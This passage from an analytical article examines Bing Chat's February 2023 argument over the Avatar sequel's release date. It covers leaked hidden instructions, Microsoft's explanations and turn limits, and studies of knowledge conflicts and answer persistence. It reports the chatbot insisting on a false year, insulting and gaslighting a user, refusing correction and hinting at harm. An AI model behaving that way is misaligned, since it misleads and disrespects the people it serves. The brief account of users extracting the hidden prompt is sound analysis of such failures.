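- On 9 February, Kevin Liu tweeted that "the date is weird" in the text he was getting, but that the chatbot kept reciting similar text. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* quotes the tweet, which does not give the date in question.
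- *I am Sydney* (2023), a blog post from 18 February, describes a chat in which Bing Chat explained that it could tell the speakers apart because each message began with the label "Human" or "Sydney". The longer copy has the same labels. The chatbot also quoted a first sentence that matches the February rules.
- A still later copy, which includes the added rules on disagreement, has a version of the same fusion conversation. It gives the same starting time, to the second.

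The second clue is weak because a chatbot's account of how it works may be a guess. The last clue is the strongest because a sample that was in the prompt in December and again after the arguments was probably there in between.

### Whether the old dates pulled the model towards 2022

The model was supposed to imitate the sample conversation, and these dates suggest that it may have got the year wrong by imitating the conversation's period as well as its style. On 30 October 2022, *Wakanda Forever* was still 12 days from release and the *Avatar* sequel 47. The sample in bigeagle's copy also contains the year 2022 six times, in the starting time, a search query, the results and the reply, and does not contain 2023. Kevin Liu made the general point to Ars Technica that a model has "nothing but the text you give it", so even a good reasoner could be misled.

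The transcript is evidence against the strong form of this idea, that the model mistook the sample's date for the current one. In both film disputes, the false date was in February, and only the year seems to have been wrong. Bing Chat also told Curious_Evolver to wait about ten months, but the wait from 30 October would have been less than seven weeks.

The December date would explain the error even less well. By 19 December the *Avatar* sequel had been out for three days and *Wakanda Forever* for more than five weeks, so taking that as the current date would not lead a model to call either film unreleased. The date was probably not in the February text anyway. If Human B was always the current user, the line above Curious_Evolver's conversation would have given the time that conversation started.

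A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, in which the sample made the model slightly more likely to write "2022" wherever it had to give a year. But the sample isn't needed to explain the choice. The conversation already provided a stronger reason to write "2022", because that was the latest year in which the film could still be unreleased.

The sample might do more to explain the first mistake, the claim that the film was not out yet. In bigeagle's copy, its first search query is "latest nuclear fusion experiment South Korea 2022". A model that followed this example in February 2023 might have added "2022" to a search for *Avatar* showings and received pages from before the release. The same query has no year in the later copy, although Microsoft may have removed it for some other reason. This explanation remains a guess without Bing Chat's own queries from the second turn.

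Anyone with access to the original model could test both ideas by changing the dates in the sample to 2021 or 2023, running the *Avatar* conversation many times with each version, and counting how often the false claim and the false year changed too. Nobody has published such a test.

### The same instructions for everyone

The instructions came at the start of every conversation, including the ones that went well. Bing Chat presumably had much the same rules when it apologized to Todd Bishop and gave another tester the correct year as when it insulted Harry McCracken. So the rules alone can't explain why it quarreled with only some users. They might have made quarrels more common overall, but measuring that would require testing the same model under different instructions.

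The complaint from India that Willison (2023) found also counts against any explanation based on particular phrases in the February rules. In November 2022, weeks before Human B asked about the farm store, the chat mode told a user in a dispute unrelated to film dates, "I do not learn or change from your feedback". Microsoft may have been using a different model and different instructions by February, but the chat mode refused correction in much the same way.

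The lack of a rule for handling corrections probably mattered more than the wording of the existing rules. Without one, the model's reply to "you are wrong" depended on its training and on the conversation so far. Parakhin attributed the arguments with users to long chats, in which he said the model became confused about who had said what.

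## What Microsoft said went wrong and what it changed

Microsoft gave its first explanation on 15 February 2023, eight days after the launch. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, it reported that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up. It also acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone.

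The company suggested two causes. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes picked up the user's tone, which could produce a style Microsoft hadn't intended. According to the post, this took "a lot of prompting", so most users would never run into it.

### Mixed-up speakers

Parakhin gave a more specific explanation on Twitter. He said that long conversations had "a tagging issue" and that the model mixed up "who said what". As a result, he said, it was "just continuing the pattern: someone is arguing, most likely it will continue". He advised users to refresh the chat.

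Only labels in the text the model reads show whether the user or the chatbot wrote a passage. If the labels are faulty, or the model gives them too little weight, the text reads as a quarrel between two people, and the model may continue it from either side. Parakhin described an extreme case in which a user wrote rude or strange messages for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next message instead of replying to the last one.

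The suggestion buttons may have made this easier, since the model already had to write possible user messages in every turn. But Parakhin did not mention the buttons.

He makes two separate claims, that the model mixed up the speakers and that arguments tend to continue. The second could be true without the first. A model that correctly tracks which side of the conversation is its own may still write another angry reply, because one angry reply usually follows another.

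### How the explanations fit the Avatar argument

Bing Chat had both the film and the year wrong by the fifth turn of the *Avatar* conversation, so length does not explain how the argument began, unless five turns was long by Parakhin's standards. It may have been, because he set no threshold and said that most people used Bing Chat for one to three turns.

The user's tone doesn't explain much either. At worst, Curious_Evolver was blunt, writing "you are wrong trust me on this one". Bing Chat did echo that message, replying that it was not wrong and adding, "Trust me on this one." But the user had not called it unreasonable or stubborn, and its replies became harsher after the user asked about its tone and said they had good intentions. If the model had been copying the user's tone, its replies should have become gentler.

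Bing Chat also showed little sign of having lost track of who was claiming what. From the sixth reply to the tenth, it consistently defended 2022 and treated 2023 as the user's mistake. The insults fit Parakhin's theory better. In its eleventh reply, Bing Chat called the user "wrong, confused, and rude", words that applied to its own conduct. A model that had mistakenly attributed its own behavior to the user might write that, but so might a model imitating a quarrel, since people in quarrels often accuse each other of their own faults.

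Two of the other disputes fit the theory better. Bing Chat claimed that one user had said they had no friends, though the user had never typed that. It told another user that they were the one who had thought the year was 2022.

The most useful part of Parakhin's account is the idea that the model tends to continue an argument once it has started. By the ninth turn, the conversation contained several rounds of contradiction, so the model was likely to produce more. This doesn't explain why the model stuck to its claim about the film after the first correction, when there was hardly any argument to continue.

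Microsoft offered no separate explanation for the wrong dates. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported that users said Bing Chat got basic questions about the current year wrong, among other errors. The only specific issue the spokesperson mentioned to Fortune was long conversations.

Microsoft came closest to offering a remedy for factual errors in its first-week post. It said that Bing struggled with very recent information, such as live sports scores. For questions about figures in financial reports and similar facts, Microsoft planned to give the model four times as much text from its sources. More text might have helped Bing Chat learn that the film was showing. But Bing Chat gave the correct date in the third turn and abandoned it two turns later, so a lack of information can't have been the whole problem.

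### What the testing missed

Parakhin called the trouble "a genuine surprise". He said the chat mode had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without a single complaint of this type. He also said the team had been focused on accuracy, security and responsible AI. He was wrong about the complaints, since a user in India had reported rude, argumentative replies in the November 2022 forum thread that Willison found.

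Microsoft did test long conversations before the launch, using a simulated user. In its April document, Microsoft describes how this worked for harmful content:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful replies.
2. A program played the user, following a template, and talked to Bing Chat.
3. GPT-4 labeled the resulting conversations, using guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists use.
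4. The company calculated a score from the labels.

Microsoft also had measures for ungrounded statements and for attempts to get around the rules. Microsoft doesn't describe a test in which the user correctly says an answer is wrong.

Parakhin acknowledged that when the system tested itself, it was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". But Curious_Evolver was also fairly nice. To find this problem, a simulated user would have needed to know a fact that Bing Chat had wrong and keep repeating it.

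### Whether the model lacked human-feedback training

Some outsiders suspected that Microsoft had released a model without enough reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that training, people rate the model's replies, and they would presumably have given a low rating to one that insulted a customer in an argument about the date.

Willison compared Bing Chat with ChatGPT, which had received such training. ChatGPT had been public since the end of November without producing anything like the strange conversations that Bing Chat produced within days. Willison had assumed that Microsoft used the same technique, but the leaked rules made him suspect that it had relied on written instructions instead. The comparison with ChatGPT is reasonable evidence for this, but the rules are much weaker evidence because a company can use both methods.

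Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, developed the idea in an online comment. Branwen guessed that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early GPT-4 but kept back its feedback data, and that Microsoft had then hurriedly trained the model to imitate sample dialogues. Willison (2023) linked to the comment and said that it matched some of his own suspicions. Branwen had three main arguments:

- Microsoft had little time. Bing Chat came out about ten weeks after ChatGPT, and RLHF is difficult to set up.
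- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the new model, had described the safety work in some detail. She mentioned fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), simulated conversations and automatic labeling, but not reinforcement learning.
- Bing Chat's conversations tended to get steadily worse once they had gone wrong, while ChatGPT usually returned to normal.

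The last argument depends on how imitation training and RLHF differ. A model trained to imitate good dialogues rarely sees what should follow a bad reply. Once it writes one, the conversation no longer resembles its training examples, so its next reply is more likely to be odd, which makes the conversation odder still. In RLHF, people rate replies the model wrote, including bad ones, so it has more chance to learn how to recover. This fits the *Avatar* conversation quite well, because each false or hostile reply became part of the text from which the model produced the next one.

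The argument about time is weaker. Microsoft says it began examining GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022 and tested it jointly with OpenAI, so the companies had perhaps six months rather than ten weeks. Bird's silence about RLHF is also hard to interpret, because she said Microsoft was working with OpenAI on fine-tuning, and many researchers use that term for RLHF as well.

When Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of GPT-4, Branwen said the theory had been confirmed. But in that announcement, Microsoft did not say how it or OpenAI had trained the model.

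The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had suggested early in 2023 that Microsoft move more slowly. OpenAI's staff reportedly warned that this version of GPT-4 needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or "bizarre" responses would take time, but Microsoft released the chatbot anyway.

Branwen took this as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. But "more training" could have meant a first round of RLHF, another round, or something else. The sources may also have wanted to shift the blame to Microsoft, since the article was about friction between the two companies.

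Parakhin's remarks are ambiguous. On 1 March 2023 he said that a new setting in Bing Chat switched between "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. Branwen thought this might mean that Bing Chat had only just started using RLHF. But if ten weeks was too short to set up RLHF, so were the two and a half weeks since the *Avatar* argument. Branwen answered that OpenAI could have supplied the finished models. That is possible, but then OpenAI might also have supplied such a model before the launch.

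Bing Chat's behavior doesn't settle the question either. Other commentators pointed out that Microsoft might have used RLHF with different raters or different rating instructions. If the raters had rewarded a lively character, for example, the training could have made the model more argumentative.

In April 2026, Parakhin, by then at the e-commerce company Shopify, gave some support to the idea that the character was deliberate. He told the podcast Latent Space that "it wasn't by accident that, uh, Sydney was Sydney". He said his team had put a lot of effort into "personality shaping", as he had done earlier with Alice, a digital assistant from the Russian company Yandex. He said they had learned that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because that "draws people in".

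He also said that the first version of Sydney, released in India, ran on Turing-Megatron, a model Microsoft developed with Nvidia, rather than on an OpenAI model. He recalled users complaining then that the chatbot was gaslighting them.

If his account is right, the quarrelsome manner came partly from a character that Microsoft designed, not only from an OpenAI model that lacked RLHF. An earlier version on a different model, Turing-Megatron, drew similar complaints. But that model may have had no RLHF either, so the lack of it could still have contributed to the manner of both versions.

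His memory may also be unreliable. In 2023 he said test markets had produced no complaints of this type, but in 2026 he described some. He did not say how the team had shaped the personality. A polite character with an edge is also very different from one that denies what year it is.

The February model was probably less finished than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March. It is not known whether it had received no human-feedback training, a little, or training towards the wrong character.

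### The new limits

Microsoft acted quickly on its theory about long chats. During 2023, it made these changes:

- On 17 February, it limited each conversation to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a second post with the same main title, repeated that very long chats could confuse the model. After five turns, users had to start a new conversation.
- In the following week, it raised the limits to 6 turns and 60 a day. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the announcement, which also promised 100 a day soon. The same announcement, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, said that testing of a tone selector would begin.
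- Around the start of March, the selector reached most users. They could now choose "Precise" for shorter answers closer to search, "Creative" for longer ones, or "Balanced". Microsoft also added a counter showing how many turns were left.
- It next allowed 8 turns per conversation, with the daily limit at 100, as gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported.
- By 1 June, the limits were 30 turns and 300 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

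Parakhin described the cap as "Not the best way—just the fastest". He said Microsoft had only recently discovered how far long conversations could drift. Users often changed the subject, and the model would then try to continue the previous conversation. Microsoft could detect a change of subject by running a model an extra time, but that would use more computing capacity and keep people on the waitlist longer.

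gHacks took the increase to eight turns as a sign that "the tagging system is working". If so, Microsoft may have fixed the mix-up of speakers that Parakhin described. But the company was also under pressure from users who wanted longer chats, so the higher limit is weak evidence of a technical repair.

The tone selector addressed a different problem. Parakhin said the team could make Bing Chat either creative or well grounded, but that it was "super-hard to get both". A version that kept strictly to its sources was boring, often said it didn't know, and could still repeat errors from the search results. He said the chatbot lacked a suitable tone of voice, because it shouldn't sound so confident when it might be wrong.

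That is more relevant to the *Avatar* dispute than anything in the company's blog posts. A less confident Bing Chat might still have said the film was unreleased but been less likely to blame the user's phone. Microsoft did not say whether "Precise" made the chatbot less confident.

### The revised instructions

Microsoft also seems to have rewritten the chatbot's hidden instructions. A later copy of them keeps most of the February rules but adds several near the top:

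- The chatbot must refuse to discuss itself, its opinions or its rules.
- It must refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience.
- It must refuse to have "argumentative discussions" with the user.
- When it disagrees with the user, it must stop replying and end the conversation.
- Its replies must not be "accusing, rude, controversial or defensive".

Some smaller edits seem to address the same problem. The later copy drops "defensible" from the rule on reasoning and adds "polite" to the list of qualities replies should have.

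The sample conversation shows how the rule on disagreement was supposed to work. Before an ordinary reply, the model writes that it will continue because there is no disagreement, confrontation or adversarial behavior. When the user asks, "Will you harm me if I harm you first?", the model omits this line and replies that it would prefer not to continue the conversation. So the model had to predict whether a disagreement was taking place, much as it predicted whether a search was necessary.

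The evidence for the later rules is weaker than for the February rules, which several people extracted separately. The later rules survive in two copies with the same wording and nearly the same file name, so both probably come from one extraction. Microsoft confirmed the February rules but has not confirmed the later ones.

The sample conversation supposedly began on 30 October 2022, but it includes a search result from 13 December. Either Microsoft edited the sample or the copy is partly garbled.

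Other evidence suggests that the new rules are real:

- Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Bing Chat stopped discussing itself on the day the five-turn limit began. This matches the first new rule.
- An early user who had extracted the instructions many times said that they changed when Microsoft updated Bing.
- The question about harm closely resembles Bing Chat's statement to Marvin von Hagen, which Willison quoted on 15 February, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Microsoft probably added the question after that became news.
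- In its notes on the March update, Microsoft said that it had improved behavior that made some replies seem "defensive or adversarial". It did not say how.

The substance of the new rules is therefore probably right, although the exact wording is less certain.

The changes did not give the model a clearer instruction to check a disputed answer. The later version dropped the requirement to search whenever results might help, which was the wording that best covered a user's objection. It does say that users may be seeking information "explicitly or implicitly", and an objection might count as an implicit request.

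The later sample does put more emphasis on grounding. The line before the fusion answer now mentions making sure that "all the facts" come from the search results, where the earlier copy mentioned only links. But the answer that follows contains the false statement that the South Korean team had achieved a net energy gain. A laboratory in California had done so, in a different experiment. The search extract put a caption about the South Korean reactor next to a sentence about the energy gain, and the sample answer combined the two.

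### What the changes would have done for Curious_Evolver

With a five-turn limit, the *Avatar* conversation would have ended just after Bing Chat changed the year to 2022. Bing Chat would still have apologized for giving the correct date and told Curious_Evolver to wait ten months for a film that was already out, but it would not have insulted them. With a sixth turn, it would also have suggested that they were confused, and with eight, it would have blamed their phone. The 30 turns allowed in June would have been enough for the whole argument, so by then Microsoft was relying on its other changes to prevent such arguments.

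The rule on disagreement could have ended the conversation even earlier, in the fourth turn, when the user pointed out that the film must be out. A polite goodbye would have been much better than what happened, but Bing Chat would still not have corrected its claim about the film or searched again.

The rule also applied whether the user was right or wrong. Bing Chat would have had to treat Curious_Evolver the same way as the person who claimed that Gertrude von Splonk was king of Spain. Taken literally, the rule would even have prevented the apology to Todd Bishop, because Bing Chat would have had to leave the conversation when he objected instead of admitting its mistake.

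One advantage of ending a conversation was that the next one began without the false claim in its text. The model might then run a different search or produce a better answer, and another tester who asked about the date got the right year. But this helped only users who suspected that the first answer was wrong, because someone who believed that the film was unreleased would have had no reason to ask again.

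Microsoft's April document treats the tone of long chats and the accuracy of answers as separate problems. Microsoft cites the turn limits as its response to "conversational drift", its name for the trouble with very long chats. It offers links to sources, and advice to check them, as its response to ungrounded answers, which it admits may be more common on precise dates. The *Avatar* argument involved both problems, but neither remedy required the model to recheck an answer that a user had challenged.

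## Experiments on models whose evidence contradicts what they learned

Most of the text Bing Chat's model learned from was written before October 2021, when the *Avatar* sequel was more than a year away. On 12 February 2023, its input probably included that day's date and may have included web pages showing that the film was out. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between what a model learned in training and what its input says a knowledge conflict.

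In experiments, models usually accept a single clear document even when it contradicts their training. So if Bing Chat had read only one clear page about the film's release, it would probably have answered correctly. But the experiments also found conditions in which models tend to keep an old answer, and some of those may have applied to Bing Chat.

### Measuring a conflict

The basic experiment has four steps:

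1. Ask a question without any documents and record the model's answer. Researchers call this answer the model's prior, or its belief.
2. Find or write a document that gives a different answer.
3. Ask the question again with the document in the input.
4. Count how often the answer changes.

A model can fail by changing its answer when it should keep it, or by keeping its answer when it should change it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) defines an error rate for each failure. In its notation, r(q) is the model's answer to question q without a document, and r(q|c) is its answer when it also reads document c.

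- **Prior bias** is how often r(q|c) is wrong in cases where c is right but r(q) was wrong. The model keeps a wrong belief against correct evidence.
- **Context bias** is how often r(q|c) is wrong in cases where r(q) was right but c is wrong. The model drops a correct belief for false evidence.

A useful test has to measure both biases, because a model could avoid context bias entirely by ignoring every document, or prior bias by copying every document.

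Wu and colleagues collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places, each with a text containing the correct answer. They then altered the answer in the text, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and tested six models.

The models kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases where only the document was right. They adopted the document's false answer much more often when only their own answer was right, from 31% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus to 63% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

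Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their first answer, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability the model gave to the words of that answer. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. The drop was among the larger ones for questions about years.

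Models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer when it was far from their own. In one example, GPT-4o initially answered that a congressman had become chairman of a House committee in 1975. It switched to 1965 when a document gave that year, but kept 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053.

Bing Chat's model may have assigned a high probability to the sequel being unreleased, since nearly all its training data about the film came from before the release. But a December 2022 release was plausible, because the film was due that month.

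GPT-4 also followed documents less when instructed to use its own judgment than when instructed to stick to the text. The February rules for Bing Chat were closer to the stricter instruction, because they limited some replies to facts from the search results. That makes it less likely that Bing Chat read a clear, current page and ignored it.

### Evidence on both sides

A web search usually returns several documents. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how models respond when some documents support their belief and others contradict it. One of the eight models was OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4, the model most closely related to Bing Chat's in any of these experiments.

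The researchers first had each model answer a question and write a short passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote an equally fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers discarded cases in which a passage did not support its answer or the model changed its mind after reading its own passage, so only firm beliefs remained. Finally, the model read one or more passages and chose between its own answer, the other answer and "uncertain".

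The measure was the memorization ratio, M = fₘ / (fₘ + f꜀), where fₘ is how often the model chose its own answer and f꜀ is how often it chose the other one. On a set of factual questions about people, places and works, the results included these:

| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT kept its answer | GPT-4 kept its answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
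| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

When no passage supported its answer, GPT-4 nearly always changed it. With one supporting passage, it kept its answer about half the time, even when two passages contradicted it. GPT-4 had answered almost half of the original questions wrongly, so it wasn't keeping its answers because they were correct. On questions about the most popular subjects, it kept its answer about 80% of the time when given one passage for and one against it.

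This could easily apply to the *Avatar* question. The film was a very popular subject, and an old page announcing its release for 16 December 2022 would have supported what Bing Chat had learned. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that if Bing Chat had found one old page and one current page, it might well have followed the old one.

Contradictory search results are common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and others (2025) that 25% of open-domain questions bring up contradictory evidence even when the question is clear. The 2025 study is separate from the audit of Bing Chat's citations.

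Newer models still have trouble with conflicting evidence. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested agents, systems that let a language model search and use other tools over many steps. They gave the agents either two passages that agreed or two that contradicted each other. An agent running on GPT-5 answered 58.4% of questions correctly when the passages agreed and 3.2% when they didn't. Accuracy also fell by more than 30 percentage points for the other agents with results on this test.

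Some of that loss may come from the scoring, which checked replies against a reference answer and could have penalized those that laid out both sides. Harder search tasks, where conflicts arose along the way, showed no consistent loss, but the agents often mentioned a conflict early and then didn't follow it up.

### Current models with a search engine

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the documents. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) instead let models search for 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, and stated the current date in every prompt.

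One example resembles the *Avatar* question. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, ran one search and got 18 results. It answered that he was without opening any of them, and cited an outdated article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had become CEO five months earlier.

With search, the models answered 86% to 95% of direct questions correctly, but they often relied on the short extracts in the list of results without opening the pages. Across seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it.

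That comparison alone doesn't prove that reading the page helps, because the models may have opened pages more often for easier questions. So the researchers also put the right page into the prompt. One open model had endorsed an outdated claim about a sports player in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself. It made no such errors when the page was in the prompt.

The longer copy of Bing Chat's instructions shows search results as titles, web addresses and short extracts. If the real system worked that way, Bing Chat always answered from extracts, and an extract from an old article might give a release date without showing when the article was written. Microsoft's plan to supply four times as much source text for some factual questions would have helped.

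Even the full page did not always get the models to name a player's new club. Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models, which process text through a series of layers, and tracked how strongly each layer favored the old or new club. In two of the models' failures, the new club led for several layers before the old one overtook it near the end. So the page affected the model's calculations, but not enough to change the answer.

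A model also has no internal way to confirm events that happened after its training. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested whether current models could identify fabricated news passages, and the models labeled nearly half of the genuine ones as fabricated. This tendency could make a model reject a true report, though in the same experiments models readily changed their forecasts after reading an invented article.

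### Why a model's sense of the present lags

People keep writing about a year for many years after it ends. When a company collects training text in late 2021, it finds a decade of writing about 2011 but only a few months about the summer of 2021. The newest facts therefore appear rarely in the training data, and less often than the older versions they replaced.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked Meta's Llama 2 test questions and compared its answers with the correct ones for each year. The model's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct ones for 2019.

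The model had learned many of the newer facts but didn't use them by default. When the researchers added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" and a few examples, its score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.4 out of 100. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, traced part of the cause to the training text. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well models predicted each version. They called the month whose versions a model predicted best its effective cutoff, to distinguish it from the cutoff the developer reports.

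RedPajama, an open model, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its data were versions from before 2023. Collections of web pages contain many old copies, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly.

The lag is avoidable. Models trained on a different collection, with three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 deliberately included, had an effective cutoff of that month.

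Bing Chat may have had such a lag, but its input probably also included the date. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested how much it helps to tell a model what year it is. They measured a model's sense of the present in two ways:

- They asked it directly for the current year.
- They gave it phrases such as "In 2019 there" and looked at the next word. A model that puts 2019 in the past will favor "was", and one that puts it in the present or future will favor "is" or "will". The first year for which the present and future forms become more likely than the past ones is the model's implied current year.

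In 13 models without chat training, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The lag for facts in *Set the Clock* was much larger, so a model can place the present fairly accurately and still give outdated answers.

The researchers then stated a different year in the system prompt, testing all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 on a small open model with extra training on prompts that state the year. When asked, the model named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its writing matched the stated year in only 1.7% of cases. For example, when told it was 1988, the model would give the year as 1988 but still write about 2010 in the past tense.

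Bing Chat did something similar in the *Avatar* argument when it gave the correct date in the third turn, then said in the fourth that the film's release was still in the future. A model trained on text written before October 2021 might well treat December 2022 as the future, even after stating the correct date.

The result may also help explain the fifth turn, when Bing Chat changed the year instead of its claim about the film. In the small model, the stated year was easy to change, but the implied year was not. If Bing Chat's model was similar, it was likely to change the stated year when the two conflicted.

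However, the 1.7% figure overstates the problem for Bing Chat. Most of the 351 years were decades or centuries from the model's own time, whereas Bing Chat needed to move forward by less than two years. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the small model's implied year moved to 2029. Results also varied widely between models, and in one with 27 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training produces), the implied year matched 53.3% of the time.

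### Which step failed in the Avatar conversation

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) divides the failures of a model with search into stages. The model can write a bad query, such as one with the wrong year, or the search engine can return nothing useful. The model can also get the right page and still answer wrongly, because other pages distract it or it misreads the right one.

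The *Avatar* conversation adds three more possibilities. Bing Chat may not have searched at all, it may have disregarded the date, or it may have compared two dates wrongly. The transcript helps with only some of these:

| Possible failure | What the transcript shows |
| --- | --- |
| No search | Unknown, because the published text includes no search lines |
| A bad query, such as one with "2022" in it | Unknown |
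| Only old pages in the results | Unknown |
| A current page in the results, but the reply followed an old one or misread the page | Unknown |
| No access to the date | Very unlikely, because Bing Chat gave the correct date in the third turn |
| A wrong comparison of two dates | Visible in the fourth turn |
| Disregard for the correct date | Visible from the fifth turn |

The four unknowns all concern the second turn, when Bing Chat first said that the film was unreleased.

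Research on later models roughly shows which failures are common, but not which one happened here. According to Kale (2026), cited by Walters and colleagues, four models searched on between 87.5% and 93.9% of the questions that required it. Hu and colleagues found that the two best models they tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed mostly after retrieving the right evidence, usually because conflicting pages misled them. But many of the questions in that study came from sets designed to be difficult, and a question about a current film is much easier. In early 2023, not searching or searching badly may have been a more common cause of failure.

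Hu and colleagues also describe a test that could have distinguished most of the possible causes. The tester first checks whether the right evidence was in the search results, then runs the model again with only the correct page. If the model still fails, it can't interpret the page. If it succeeds, the tester adds the other search results, and if the model now fails, they are distracting it. Microsoft could have done this for the *Avatar* question if it had kept the queries and results from the second turn. It has not published any such test.

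Bing Chat put two dates in the wrong order in the fourth turn but compared the years correctly one turn later, so the mistake did not come from a general inability to compare dates. More likely, its claim about the film led it to the wrong answer, whether it had learned that claim in training, read it on an old page or only written it two turns earlier.

By then, Bing Chat had evidence both for and against its claim that the film was unreleased, as in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. Its own earlier reply supported the claim, and the date and the user contradicted it. In the experiment, GPT-4 often kept its original answer when given evidence on both sides. But the two cases are only roughly similar, because GPT-4 was given passages that directly stated one answer or the other, while Bing Chat had to infer from the date that the film had been released. The March version of GPT-4 used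 in the experiment may also have behaved differently from the one Microsoft used in February.

In all of these experiments, the contrary evidence came from documents or from a date in the prompt. Most ended after a single answer, and even when agents worked through many steps, no user told the agents they were wrong. From the sixth turn on, Curious_Evolver was Bing Chat's main source of evidence against its claim. For example, Bing Chat had only the user's report of the date on their phone, so it could reject that date by doubting the phone or the user.

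## Experiments on models that are challenged after giving an answer

From the second turn on, Bing Chat's input included its own earlier replies as well as Curious_Evolver's messages. Researchers have measured how such replies affect later ones by hiding them, planting errors in them or having a user object to them. Models often stick to an answer when they can see that they gave it. But they also often drop correct answers when a user objects, so we wouldn't necessarily expect Bing Chat to insist on the wrong year.

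### How an earlier reply becomes evidence

Bing Chat's model predicted each reply from a text with three parts:

- **I**, the instructions, probably including the date, and any search results
- **U**, the user's messages
- **A**, the chatbot's own earlier replies

The probability that the next reply gives the year as 2022 is P("2022" | I, U, A). If the chatbot's earlier replies were deleted, the probability would be P("2022" | I, U). Comparing the two shows how much the chatbot's own words contribute.

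In the third turn of the *Avatar* argument, A contained the claim that the film was not out yet, but the user asked directly for the date and the model gave the right one. By the fifth turn, A contained both the correct date and the claim about the film, which contradicted each other. The model answered that it was 2022 and apologized for having said otherwise, and A then included both the answer and the apology. People rarely take back a correction they have just made, so a model trained on human writing would now assign "2022" a higher probability. The instructions had not changed, and the user was only adding evidence for 2023, but each time Bing Chat repeated the false year, it added another statement of it to A.

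Nobody outside Microsoft could have measured these probabilities for Bing Chat, but researchers have studied the same effect in other models. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states it as an inequality for conversations in which the user reveals a task bit by bit:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

On average, the model is more likely to be right if it can't see its own replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real chat. A user asked for code that used one statistical method, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its first program, which caused a bug in the second. When the first program was removed from the conversation, the model wrote correct code.

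The inequality doesn't hold for every conversation. When Huang and colleagues removed all earlier replies from a large set of real chats, quality fell slightly, because users sometimes refer back to what the chatbot said. One-sentence summaries of the replies often worked as well as the full text. But a summary of Bing Chat's fifth reply would presumably still have included the claim that it was 2022.

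### False reasons for a false answer

Three months after the *Avatar* argument, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 invented support for their own mistakes. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of these kinds:

- Is this number prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Did a US senator ever represent this state and attend this college? (Always no.)
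- Given a list of twelve flights, can you get from one city to another? (Always no.)

A model that got one of these questions wrong usually gave a specific false reason, such as an incorrect factor of the number or a flight that wasn't on the list. The researchers then asked the model about that reason alone in a new conversation. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, it said that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

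| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers about prime numbers | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| Wrong answers about senators | 30.6% | 87.0% |
| Wrong answers about flights | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| False reasons the model rejected when asked separately (average) | 67.4% | 87.0% |

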